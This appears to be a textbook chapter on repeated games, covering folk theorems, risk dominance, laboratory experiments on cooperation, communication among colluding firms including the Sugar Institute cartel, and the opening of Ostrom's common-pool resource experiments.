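In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's theorem covers every point inside the kite, including some unattractive bargains. Suppose both players cooperate in two rounds out of every three, and Row defects in the third while Column cooperates. Row then averages 3⅔ and Column 2. With a discount factor of 0.75 this is an equilibrium, since Column would get only 1 a round if he refused to go along.

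Fudenberg and Maskin replaced the single-game equilibrium payoff with the minimum payoff each player can guarantee himself. They proved that in any two-player game, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than his minimum can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. This adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player his minimum. The range of payoffs does grow considerably in a market where two firms choose how much to produce, because both make a profit in the single-game equilibrium but either can flood the market and leave the other with no profit.

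Flooding the market also hurts the firm that does it, so the threat is credible only if the firm has a reason to carry it out. In Fudenberg and Maskin's equilibrium, both players hold each other to the minimum for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either fails to punish, the count starts again. A player is willing to punish because that is the quickest way back to cooperation.

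With three or more players, the theorem also needs a *dimension condition*. The set of feasible payoffs that give everyone more than his minimum must have as many dimensions as there are players, so for three players it must be a solid, not a flat sheet or a line. Fudenberg and Maskin show why with a game in which three people each choose one of two options. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minimum is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below ¼. Because the three always get the same payoff, two of them cannot make the third suffer without suffering equally, and they cannot reward someone for punishing a culprit without rewarding the culprit too.

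### Why cooperation is not the only result

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. If Column will always defect, Row's best response is to defect too. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect it. Economists have often assumed that players who can cooperate in equilibrium will do so.

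One reason to doubt this is that the grim-trigger condition takes for granted that Column is also playing grim trigger. Suppose Row is unsure, and thinks Column will either play grim trigger or always defect. If δ is 0.6, the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and Row's expected totals are these:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
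| Row always defects | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to play either strategy, his expected payoff is 4.5 whichever one he plays.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply to an opponent who is as likely as not to choose it. With the chances at one half, and payoffs averaged per round, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting if

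R + (1 − δ)S + δP ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP + P.

The two δP terms cancel, which leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the running matrix this is (5 − 3 + 1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. Unlike the first threshold, it depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects. If S fell from 0 to −5, the first threshold would stay at 0.5, but the second would rise to 0.8.

Grim trigger is Row's best choice only if he is confident enough that Column will play it too, and the confidence he needs falls as δ rises. If δ is exactly 0.5, he must be certain. At 0.6 he needs a probability of one half, at 0.75 one in five, and at 0.9 about one in seventeen. Talk that raises his confidence past the required level changes his best choice, which it could never do in a single game.

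### What people do

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the random ending to laboratory experiments in 1978. First-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent when the chance of another round was about 0.1 to only 36 per cent when it was about 0.9. But their subjects faced a programmed opponent and played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether the uncertain ending mattered or only the number of rounds. His subjects were 390 students in Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued, and the chance of another round was 0, ½ or ¾. In the other half, the players knew that they would play one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the three kinds of die game. Nobody played two games with the same partner.

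Once the players had some practice, they cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single games, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was ½ and 37 per cent when it was ¾. In the first round, 46 per cent of players cooperated if the chance was ¾, against 35 per cent of those who knew that there would be four rounds. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35 per cent in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. Both kinds of game had an expected length of four rounds, so the uncertain ending itself increased cooperation.

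Dal Bó also used two payoff matrices that differed only in R and P, each by ten points. Mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round was at least 0.45 in the first matrix and 0.54 in the second. When the chance was ½, which met only the first threshold, both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds with the first matrix and 3 per cent with the second.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. At New York University, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners at random after each one. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and the chance of another round varied. The last two columns of this table give the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the games:

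| R | Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = | It is risk-dominant from δ = | Cooperated at δ = 0.5 | Cooperated at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

With practice, people cooperated less in some treatments and more in others. When R was 32 and δ was 0.5, cooperation was not an equilibrium, and first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to below 6 per cent after 110 rounds of play. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Where it was also risk-dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 per cent, though cooperation still ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. Cooperation reached a high level in every session only when R was 48 and δ was 0.75.

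These results hold up in a much larger body of data. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In people's first repeated game, 36 per cent began by cooperating where cooperation was not risk-dominant, and 54 per cent where it was. By the fifteenth game the figures were 20 and 63 per cent. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the share who began by cooperating fell from 34 per cent in the first game to 17 per cent in the fifteenth, and where it was, the share went from 51 to 53 per cent. The pooled data also help to explain the weak early results. With Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, they imply that raising the chance of another round from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in people's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth.

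Between the two thresholds, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a single game. Above the second, cooperation varies with how confident a player must be that his partner is playing grim trigger before cooperating is the better choice. In two experiments, δ was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant. In one, a player needed to see only a little more than about a 5 per cent chance that his partner was playing grim trigger, and by the seventh game 86 per cent began by cooperating. In the other, the chance had to be 35 per cent, because S was much lower, and only about a third cooperated.

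Past experience also seems to shape how confident people are that a partner will cooperate. In the pooled data, a player whose last partner had begun by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even though the new partner was almost always someone else. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore come to cooperate at different rates because of whom their members happened to meet early on.

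Newer experiments measure people's expectations directly. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reports an experiment in which 394 students at Purdue University played 25 games with Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round. Before each game, each student chose a complete strategy from a list of ten. These choices show how students would respond to a defection, which ordinary play doesn't reveal when both players cooperate throughout. The experimenters also recorded students' guesses about what the other player would do and tested their reasoning ability.

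When Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed earlier attempts to identify strategies, three simple ones accounted for most behaviour in 15 of 17 sets of conditions. These were always defecting, grim trigger and *tit-for-tat*, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Tit-for-tat's popularity is awkward for the theory because its threat to retaliate is usually not credible. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other. In the running matrix, a victim with a discount factor above two-thirds would do better to ignore the defection and get 3 a round than to retaliate and alternate between 5 and 0.

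Selfishness is enough to explain cooperation above the thresholds, and much of the evidence fits that explanation. According to the same survey, people who give more money to a stranger in a separate game do not cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium, though they do when it is not. But in the preregistered experiments in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, groups made up only of prosocial people sustained high levels of cooperation. Eugenio Proto and colleagues sorted people into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test. When the chance of another round was high, the two groups began alike, but only the high scorers learned to cooperate. In both cases, the people a player meets may matter as much as his own character, since he gains confidence in cooperation only if they cooperate.

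### Mistakes and poor information

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. Firms in a cartel often cannot see this, because a fall in sales may come from a rival's secret discount or from weak demand. Suppose that after each round Row and Column see only a signal, which is bad 10 per cent of the time when both cooperate and 90 per cent of the time when one defects. If both play grim trigger and start punishing at the first bad signal, the δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. With δ at 0.75, they average about 2.5 a round instead of 3 even if neither cheats, because sooner or later a false alarm ends their cooperation for good. They have to punish even though both know that nobody cheated, since otherwise either could cheat without being punished.

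When signals are noisy, people tend to wait for two or three bad signals before they retaliate, and they return to cooperation more quickly. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that such longer-memory strategies made up about 15 per cent of strategies when players saw each other's actions and about half when they saw noisy public signals. In several experiments with noisy signals, people at first cooperated as often as they would have with perfect information, but in some they found it hard to keep cooperating until the end.

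The problem is harder when each player sees a different signal, because neither knows what the other believes has happened. In one experiment with 16 people, random shocks sometimes gave both players the lowest payoff. Players cooperated 68 per cent of the time if they learned afterwards that a shock had occurred, and 21 per cent if they did not. But in a later, larger experiment with a 10 per cent error in what each player learned, first-round cooperation was 61 per cent with private signals, 73 per cent with public signals and 65 per cent with no error.

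In theory, private signals do less harm to cooperation if they are correlated and the degree of correlation depends on what the players did. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave participants signals of this kind. Many participants adapted their strategies to the correlation, but they cooperated no more than those with independent signals, who compensated by being more lenient.

### Many players

If everyone can see what everyone else does, a large group can in theory sustain cooperation as easily as a pair. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the required discount factor depends on what a player gains by defecting and loses afterwards, not on the number of players as such. Each of the ten herders on the shared meadow gets 7.5 a season if all hold back an animal, 9 if he alone does not, and 0 if nobody does. Under grim trigger, the required discount factor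 is (9 − 7.5)/(9 − 0), or about 0.17, much lower than the 0.5 of the two-player matrix.

Players in a large group need more confidence in one another, however. In the running matrix with δ at 0.75, a player has to put a 20 per cent chance on the other cooperating. Suppose he needs the same 20 per cent chance that nine others will all cooperate. If they decide independently, he has to think each of them about 84 per cent likely to do so. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) have extended the measure of required confidence to games with more than two players. Martinez-Martinez and Normann compared groups of up to nine people while controlling for the minimum discount factor, and found that larger groups cooperated less, though the difference was smaller where payoffs already made cooperation rare.

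In larger groups, grim trigger also punishes players who cooperated. In a two-player game, a player who retaliates hits only the one who cheated him. But if one of the ten herders puts out an extra animal and the other nine respond by doing the same, all ten end up with 0 a season instead of 7.5. The nine cannot shut him out of a meadow that is open to everyone, and herders who foresee the loss from retaliating may prefer to let him get away with it.

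Accidents make cooperation even harder to sustain. Imagine a hundred herders who share a meadow and have each agreed to keep one animal in. Each animal has a 10 per cent chance of getting out by accident, and the herders can see only how many are loose. About ten get out in an average season. If the herders stop cooperating whenever more than ten are loose, they will do so in about four seasons out of ten even if nobody cheats. If they tolerate up to twenty, false alarms almost disappear, but one cheat's animal then pushes the count above the limit only about once in a thousand seasons, so the threat hardly deters him.

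Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky have proved how severe this problem is, assuming that people sometimes act in error and that what one person can gain or lose does not grow with the group, as it cannot on a meadow of fixed size. If the group can only reward or punish everyone together, cooperation survives only if the average number of rounds grows almost exponentially with the number of people. If it can reward and punish people individually, the number of rounds needs to grow only about as fast as the number of people divided by the amount of information the group receives. Checking a few members at random each season and penalising those who have cheated can then be enough.

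In a group of strangers who keep changing partners, each person sees only what his current partner does. They can still cooperate in principle if anyone who meets a defector begins to defect, so that cheating spreads through the group and eventually returns to the person who started it. Experiments give little support to this idea. John Duffy and Jack Ochs matched people in groups of 6 or 14 with a new partner in every round, and a 0.9 chance of another round. Cooperation soon fell to the level expected in single games, while pairs who stayed together continued to cooperate. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari did find stable cooperation in groups of four, though with payoffs that favour cooperation even in a single game.

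Groups therefore often need a way to find the person responsible and put pressure on him alone. Wolitzky cites a study of rural western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, who read the minutes of school committees. Committees in ethnically mixed areas were less likely to press parents who were behind with their school fees, and their schools had less money and worse facilities. Miguel and Gugerty attribute this to the dense ties within an ethnic group, which make it possible to sanction a neighbour. Such targeted pressure may also be why Ostrom did not find grim trigger in the long-lived commons she studied.

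## Talk between players who meet repeatedly: collusion in the laboratory and at the Sugar Institute

Talk between two players who will probably meet again still doesn't bind them or directly change their payoffs. But because repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a conversation that makes Row less uncertain about what the other player will do can now lead him to cooperate out of self-interest.

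Much of the evidence comes from economists who study cartels. Firms that keep their prices high together are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and economists call this *collusion*. Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices, but firms that keep prices high without any contact usually break no law. In the standard theory of repeated games, however, the same equilibria exist whether or not the players talk.

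### How much doubt talk has to remove

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, worked out how the required discount factor depends on a player's confidence in the other. Let p be the probability, in Row's eyes, that Column will play grim trigger, and suppose that Column will otherwise always defect. In the running matrix, if Column plays grim trigger, Row's total is higher by (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) if he plays it too than if he always defects. If Column always defects, grim trigger costs Row 1, which he loses in the first round. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good for Row if

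p(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 + p)/(1 + 3p).

This gives the two familiar thresholds for δ, 0.6 when p is one half and 0.5 when p is 1. When p is 0.9 the threshold is about 0.51, so a player who is nearly sure of his partner needs only a slightly higher δ than a player who is certain. If players who cannot talk put p at one half, a conversation can change Row's best choice only when δ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Above 0.6 he would play grim trigger without talking, and below 0.5 he would defect even if p were 1.

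The band is wider if silence leaves Row more pessimistic than that, or if he stands to lose more by cooperating with a defector. For any payoffs, Andres's condition is

δ ≥ [p(T − R − P + S) + P − S]/[p(T − 2P + S) + P − S].

If S is −5 instead of 0, Row needs a δ of 0.8 when p is one half, but only about 0.57 when p is 0.9. If p is exactly 1, S drops out of the formula, because a player who is certain of his partner can ignore what happens if the partner defects. Andres used this to find out whether talk removes all of a player's doubt about his partner or only some of it.

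His subjects were 132 students at the University of Potsdam. Each played five repeated games, each against a new partner, with a 0.75 chance of another round. T was 100, R was 90 and P was 80, while S was 70 for some students and 0 for others. Some students could chat freely with their partner for 60 seconds before each game. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player must think his partner at least 33 per cent likely to play grim trigger when S is 70, and at least 80 per cent likely when S is 0. After their first choice in the first and last games, the students stated how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate.

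| | Average belief, first game | Average belief, last game | Cooperated in first round, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 70, no chat | 55% | 41% | 51% |
| S = 70, chat | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| S = 0, no chat | 35% | 16% | 22% |
| S = 0, chat | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Chat raised cooperation a great deal whether S was 70 or 0, but it did not remove all doubt, since students who could chat still cooperated less when S was 0. In the first game, first-round cooperation was almost the same in the two groups, at 90 and 87 per cent. By the fifth game, it was 100 per cent where S was 70 and 70 per cent where S was 0. In that second group, the average belief started just above the required 80 per cent and then fell below it.

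The content of the chats fits this. Andres used a clustering program to separate conversations that dealt only with the cooperative action from those that also mentioned the other action, risk or trust. In the last game with S at 0, pairs who discussed only the cooperative action cooperated in every round, while the other pairs cooperated 56 per cent of the time.

Andres proposes 0.9 as a standard value of p for players who can talk. He chose it because the students who chatted reported a median belief of about 0.9, so his experiment is not an independent test of that value. He also asked for these beliefs after the students had acted and did not pay them for accuracy, so some may have reported whatever belief justified their choice. The comparison between the two values of S is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the reported beliefs.

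Chat can have an even larger effect than this. In one version of their repeated game, Boczoń and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of players began by cooperating when they could not talk. After free chat 95 per cent did, and the cooperation rate in later rounds was 80 per cent. When they changed the chance of another round so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium, the effect of chat disappeared. Talk can evidently make people very confident that others will cooperate, but at that point the slightest doubt makes defecting the better choice.

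### Why threats did more than promises

Firms that collude talk about more than their good intentions. In its 1985 decision on a wood pulp cartel, the European Commission quoted a document about Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers. According to the document, Finncell would respect the Spanish producer ENCE's position in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere, but would reconsider if it heard of prices below 360 dollars again. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, studied which parts of such a message make collusion work.

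They condensed the repeated game into two periods, in each of which two firms choose a low, medium or high price. The second period stands for everything that would follow in a longer game. These are the payoffs to one firm, depending on its own price and its rival's:

| Own price | Period 1, rival low | Period 1, rival medium | Period 1, rival high | Period 2, rival low | Period 2, rival medium | Period 2, rival high |
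|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Taken alone, the first period has only one equilibrium, in which both firms choose the low price. The second has three, because each firm does best by matching the other's price. Two firms that choose the high price in both periods earn 60 + 120 = 180 each. A firm that agrees to this and then undercuts with the medium price earns 114 in the first period. Its total is 234 if both firms choose high in the second period, 204 if both choose medium, and 144 if both choose low. An agreement on the high price is therefore credible only if both firms expect cheating to be followed by the low price in the second period, even though this response also cuts the victim's earnings in that period from 120 to 30.

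The subjects, 346 students at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, played the game 20 times, each time with a new partner. In the first ten games nobody could talk, and by the tenth 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period. After that, some groups continued in silence. Others could tick a box to propose prices for the first period, and a third set could also tick what should happen in the second period depending on whether the partners followed the proposal. The remaining groups could chat freely before the first period, and some of these could chat again before the second.

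Collusion rose sharply in the eleventh game under all four kinds of talk. It then collapsed among the students with fixed messages, and by the last game only 12 per cent of those who could tick a punishment still chose the high price. In the groups with a single chat, collusion declined until the seventeenth game and then recovered, and 72 per cent chose the high price in the last game.

Cooper and Kühn had two assistants classify the messages people wrote, and compared the messages with how people played. People who received an explicit threat to respond to cheating with the low price were 26 percentage points less likely to break an agreement. Those who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to break one, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. Receiving a promise made no significant difference. The figures for senders may only reflect that people who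 intend to keep an agreement also like to talk about keeping it. The figure for receiving a threat is better evidence that the messages themselves changed behaviour.

Threats do not explain the initial burst of collusion, since only four people received one in the first two games with chat. Collusion recovered as threats became more common. Threats also made cheating less profitable. Cheating on an agreement raised earnings by about 24 points on average for people who had neither sent nor received a threat nor made a promise, and lowered them by about 28 for everyone else.

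Surprisingly, students who could threaten punishment by ticking a fixed message did badly. They made threats more often than those who chatted (24 per cent of pairs against 18), but nine out of ten of their threats were to drop only to the medium price, which would still leave a cheat with 204. In the chats, every explicit threat was to drop to the low price, a threat the other group could also have made. Cooper and Kühn conclude that experiments with fixed messages may underestimate the effect of talk.

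### The risk of forgiveness

Once a firm has cheated, both firms would do better to forget about it and choose the high price in the second period. If they can talk again before then, they have good reason to agree to this. A firm that foresees this will expect to be forgiven, so the threat of punishment no longer deters it from cheating, and the first agreement fails. Economists call the second bargain *renegotiation*.

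*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, 1989) proposed a stricter test for equilibria in games without a fixed end. The players' plan should never lead them into a situation that both like less than another situation in the same plan. Grim trigger fails this test because players punishing each other for ever would both rather return to cooperation. Other plans pass it. Suppose that in the running matrix a cheat has to do penance by cooperating for one round while his victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 in that round, so he does not want to let the cheat off. With δ at 0.75, cheating leaves the cheat worse off. His total for the round in which he cheats and the round of penance is 5 + 0.75 × 0 = 5, compared with 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 if he had cooperated. He accepts the penance because refusing would gain him only 1 now, and he would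 still owe it in the next round.

Cooper and Kühn designed their game so that both firms rank the three second-period equilibria in the same order, which means that any equilibrium that punishes a cheater also hurts the other firm. In theory, a second chat should therefore have made collusion impossible.

Barbara McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, used the same reasoning to argue that competition law may help firms collude by making it costly to meet, because they will meet once to set up the cartel but not again to forgive a cheat. In the running matrix with δ at 0.75, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, because the cheat loses 1.5 + 1.125 = 2.625 and gains only 2. Setting up the cartel is worth 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 to each firm, while calling off the two rounds of punishment is worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If each meeting costs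 a firm 5 in expected fines, the firms will hold the first meeting but not the second.

In the laboratory, the groups with a second chat colluded more than any others, and their collusion never declined. People did renegotiate, as the theory predicts. When one partner had cheated on an agreement, somebody proposed the high price for the second period in 89 per cent of the conversations, and in 64 per cent of those pairs both partners then chose it. Punishment was weaker than in the groups with only one chat, and cheating was profitable.

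In 73 per cent of cases the victims used the second chat to tell the cheat off, often with obscenities. "You know, they shoot you for that in Texas", one wrote. Cooper and Kühn think that most people kept their agreements to avoid such messages, a motive that renegotiation theory does not include. The evidence for this is indirect. The 56 participants who never received a reprimand broke 2 per cent of their agreements, and the 20 who received at least one broke 49 per cent. But only cheats were likely to be reprimanded, so the first group was bound to look honest. The second group cheated slightly more often after being reprimanded.

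Follow-up work supports the idea that insults mattered. When Cooper and Kühn let people send only a fixed message between the two periods, collusion did not change. Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found that a second round of fixed messages lowered cooperation in a similar game. It is less clear whether executives would behave like the students. As Cooper and Kühn note, people who disapprove of lying do not object to it in poker, and managers may see dealings with a rival firm the same way.

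### Pledges among strangers

In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) studied players who did not know whom they were dealing with. At Purdue University, groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs that changed at random every round, with a 0.95 chance of another round. Everyone saw the group's past choices, but not who had made them. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5, so cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25 if everyone responds to any defection by defecting for ever. Even so, in the groups that could not talk, all four members cooperated in fewer than three rounds out of ten.

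In some groups, each member could announce before every round that he would cooperate, would defect, or was not sure. Members announced cooperation 61 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of those who did so then cooperated. Others believed them to some extent, since people cooperated more when they saw more such announcements. Some members took advantage of that by announcing cooperation and then defecting on a trusting partner. On balance, the announcements did not significantly raise cooperation.

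Penalizing lies might seem to be the remedy. In another version, members made announcements every four rounds, and in each round any member could give up 1 point to have the whole group checked. Everyone whose choice contradicted his announcement then lost 10 points. After a check, a member who had pledged to cooperate but defected on a cooperator would have 20 points instead of the 25 he could have had by cooperating, so a pledge was reliable if somebody was likely to request a check.

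The pledges did become more reliable, and 89 per cent of those who had just made one cooperated. But only 32 per cent of announcements were now pledges to cooperate. In 63 per cent, people said they were not sure, and they then cooperated 37 per cent of the time. First-round cooperation was 65 per cent, against about 70 per cent in groups that could not talk, and groups in which all four members cooperated were rarer than in any other version. Camera and colleagues suggest that members read the absence of a pledge as a sign that a person meant to defect. The checks also cost something and did not penalise people who had said they were not sure. The outcome resembles the dilemma over whether to make a promise in a single game, where each player does better by making no promise.

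Free chat worked very well here too. Everyone in those groups cooperated in the first round, and cooperation stayed almost complete, though this rests on a single session with 20 people. Only 40 per cent of the groups discussed how to punish a defector, which seems at odds with the importance of threats in Cooper and Kühn's game. The payoffs probably explain the difference. In Camera and colleagues' experiment, δ was far above the level at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, while Cooper and Kühn's firms needed the harshest punishment available. All the groups that talked could talk again every few rounds. This did not reduce cooperation at the start of the game, although one would expect it to if the prospect of forgiveness were a serious problem.

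### Talk when cheating is hard to see

In the cases so far, every player has known for certain what happened in the previous round. When accidents can look like cheating, players can also talk about what they meant to do.

In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), 312 people in Nottingham played a repeated dilemma. Cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner either 3 or 4. Each choice had a 1/8 chance of being reversed, and players saw their partner's resulting action but not the one the partner had chosen. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In half of the sessions, each player sent a message stating which action he had chosen.

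When the partner received 4, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent, and cooperation over all rounds from 33 to 44 per cent. When the partner received 3, first-round cooperation fell with messages from 39 to 28 per cent, and overall cooperation from 25 to 21 per cent. In the first game, grim trigger is an equilibrium despite the accidents, though it is risky against someone who may always defect. It is not an equilibrium in the second game, because the gain from cooperating is so small, and accidents end cooperation so soon, that a player does better to defect at once.

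If everyone had told the truth in the second game, cooperation would have been an equilibrium, because players could have ignored accidents and punished only deliberate defections. But anyone could have defected on purpose and claimed they had meant to cooperate. Most people in the experiment were honest, though they lied more often in the second game, where the incentive to cooperate was weakest. Arechar and colleagues suspect that the messages made players more suspicious of one another in that game.

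These messages concerned facts that only the sender knew. In *On Communication and Collusion*, Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna (2016) proved that exchanging private information can help a cartel even if every firm is selfish and free to lie. In their model, each firm sees only its own sales and reports them to the others.

The method works because firms charging the same price tend to have good and bad weeks together. Suppose two firms' sales agree nine weeks out of ten when both keep to the high price, but only half the time when one secretly gives a discount. Suppose also that the discount barely changes how often the other firm has a bad week, so that without talk the other firm can hardly detect it. If both firms report at the same moment whether their week was good or bad, their reports will disagree one week in ten when both are honest and about five weeks in ten when one is cheating. The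 firms can start a price war whenever the reports disagree. Lying doesn't help a cheating firm, because it can no longer predict the other's report from its own sales. An honest firm also gains nothing by lying, since its own sales are the best guide to what its rival will report.

Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared laboratory games in which players observed each other's actions exactly, through a noisy public signal, or through noisy private signals. Talk raised joint earnings in all three. When the signals were noisy, cooperation lasted only if players could talk before every round, rather than just once at the start. Players who could talk exchanged private information, as Awaya and Krishna's model requires. They also became slower to retaliate and quicker to forgive.

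### The Sugar Institute

Cartel members seldom leave a record of what they say to each other, but the American sugar refiners did. In December 1927, firms with nearly all the country's cane sugar refining capacity founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute. The government sued it in 1931, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) used detailed notes on the Institute's weekly meetings to reconstruct how it worked.

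The refiners in the Sugar Institute agreed that each would sell only at prices and on terms it had announced publicly, and they wrote rules to make their business practices alike. They did not fix prices or divide up output. A refiner can secretly undercut his rivals without changing his list price, by giving a large buyer a quantity discount, paying part of the freight or storing the sugar for free. The rules restricted such arrangements. A concession stands out when everyone sells in the same way, and Genesove and Mullin conclude that the refiners raised prices by making price cuts easier to detect.

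In the running matrix, a player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 in each of the k rounds it takes the other player to discover the defection. Cooperation is then an equilibrium only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. The threshold for δ is the familiar 0.5 if discovery takes one round, about 0.84 if it takes four, and about 0.93 if it takes ten.

No set of rules could cover every kind of sale, so the refiners spent much of their time at the meetings interpreting and adapting what they had agreed. They also used the meetings to coordinate on steps that would benefit them all. A refiner who planned something that might look like a breach could explain it to the others beforehand. When one refiner suspected another of cheating, the group discussed whether it had. The refiners could thus ask questions before responding to a bad signal, whereas firms in the models of noisy repeated games respond mechanically.

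Some refiners cheated, and the others knew it but retaliated only to a limited extent, for example by matching the concession the cheater had offered. The agreement went on. If the refiners had played grim trigger, the first proven case of cheating would have ended the cartel. Genesove and Mullin attribute the limited retaliation partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

Mild retaliation need not conflict with theory, which allows many punishments besides grim trigger. Firms that play the running matrix every week might have a δ of 0.99. With the same noisy signal as before, which gives a false alarm one time in ten and misses a defection one time in ten, they average about 1.2 a week over the whole game under grim trigger, little better than if they had never colluded. If they defect for only two weeks after each alarm before cooperating again, they average about 2.7,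 and cheating still does not pay. One week of retaliation would be too little, because a cheat would lose slightly less than he had gained even if the alarm never failed. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years can therefore be forgiving, provided that they find out about cheating quickly.

The Sugar Institute is only one cartel, and the notes are available because the government prosecuted it. Cooper and Kühn point out that evidence of this kind comes from firms that colluded well enough to be worth prosecuting, so we learn little from it about conspirators who talked and failed. With that caveat, the refiners' conversations look more like those of Dvorak and Fehrler's subjects than like Cooper and Kühn's exchanges of threats. The refiners talked mainly to establish what had happened and what counted as cheating. The Supreme Court likewise objected to the steps they had taken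 to make sure that nobody departed from the prices they announced in advance, not to the announcements themselves.

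## Eight people and a shared resource: the Indiana laboratory experiments

Unlike the sugar refiners, who could usually find out who had given a secret discount, people who share a fishing ground often see only that the catch is smaller than it should be. In the late 1980s Ostrom and her Indiana University colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner built a laboratory game around this problem and used it to compare talk with fines. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), they disputed Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. They published a book on the experiments in 1994, and Ostrom summarised the results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999).

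### The game

Eight people sit at separate terminals. In every round each receives the same number of tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and divides them between two markets. One market pays 5 cents a token whatever anybody does. The other is the common pool. If the group puts X tokens into it in total, the pool yields

23X − 0.25X²

cents, and each player gets a share of this in proportion to the tokens he put in. Ostrom's 1999 article prints the second number as 25, which would mean that even a single token lost money. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives 0.25, and only that fits the earnings Ostrom reports. The experimenters did not mention fish or timber, and they gave the players tables from which to read off what any choice would earn.

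Each token in the pool returns 23 − 0.25X cents, where X is the total number invested there. The first few tokens therefore earn far more than the 5 cents they would earn in the safe market, but each additional token lowers the return on every token in the pool by a quarter of a cent. At 72 tokens, the pool also returns 5 cents a token.

The group's gain from using the pool is the yield minus the 5 cents per token it could have earned elsewhere, or 18X − 0.25X². This is greatest at X = 36, an average of 4.5 tokens each, where the gain is 324 cents a round. The group's *efficiency* is its actual gain as a share of those 324 cents.

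A player who cares only about his own earnings stops at a different point. If he puts in x tokens, he gains x(18 − 0.25X). One more token earns him another 18 − 0.25X but takes a quarter of a cent off each of the x he already has there. He stops when

18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0,

which means that his best investment is 36 minus half of what the other seven put in. If all eight reason this way, X is 8x, and the equation gives x = 8. The group invests 64 tokens and gains 128 cents, which is 40 per cent of the maximum.

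| | Tokens in the pool | Return per token | Gain per player | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 36 | 14 cents | 40.5 cents | 100% |
| Equilibrium | 64 | 7 cents | 16 cents | 40% |
| Pool no better than the safe market | 72 | 5 cents | 0 | 0% |

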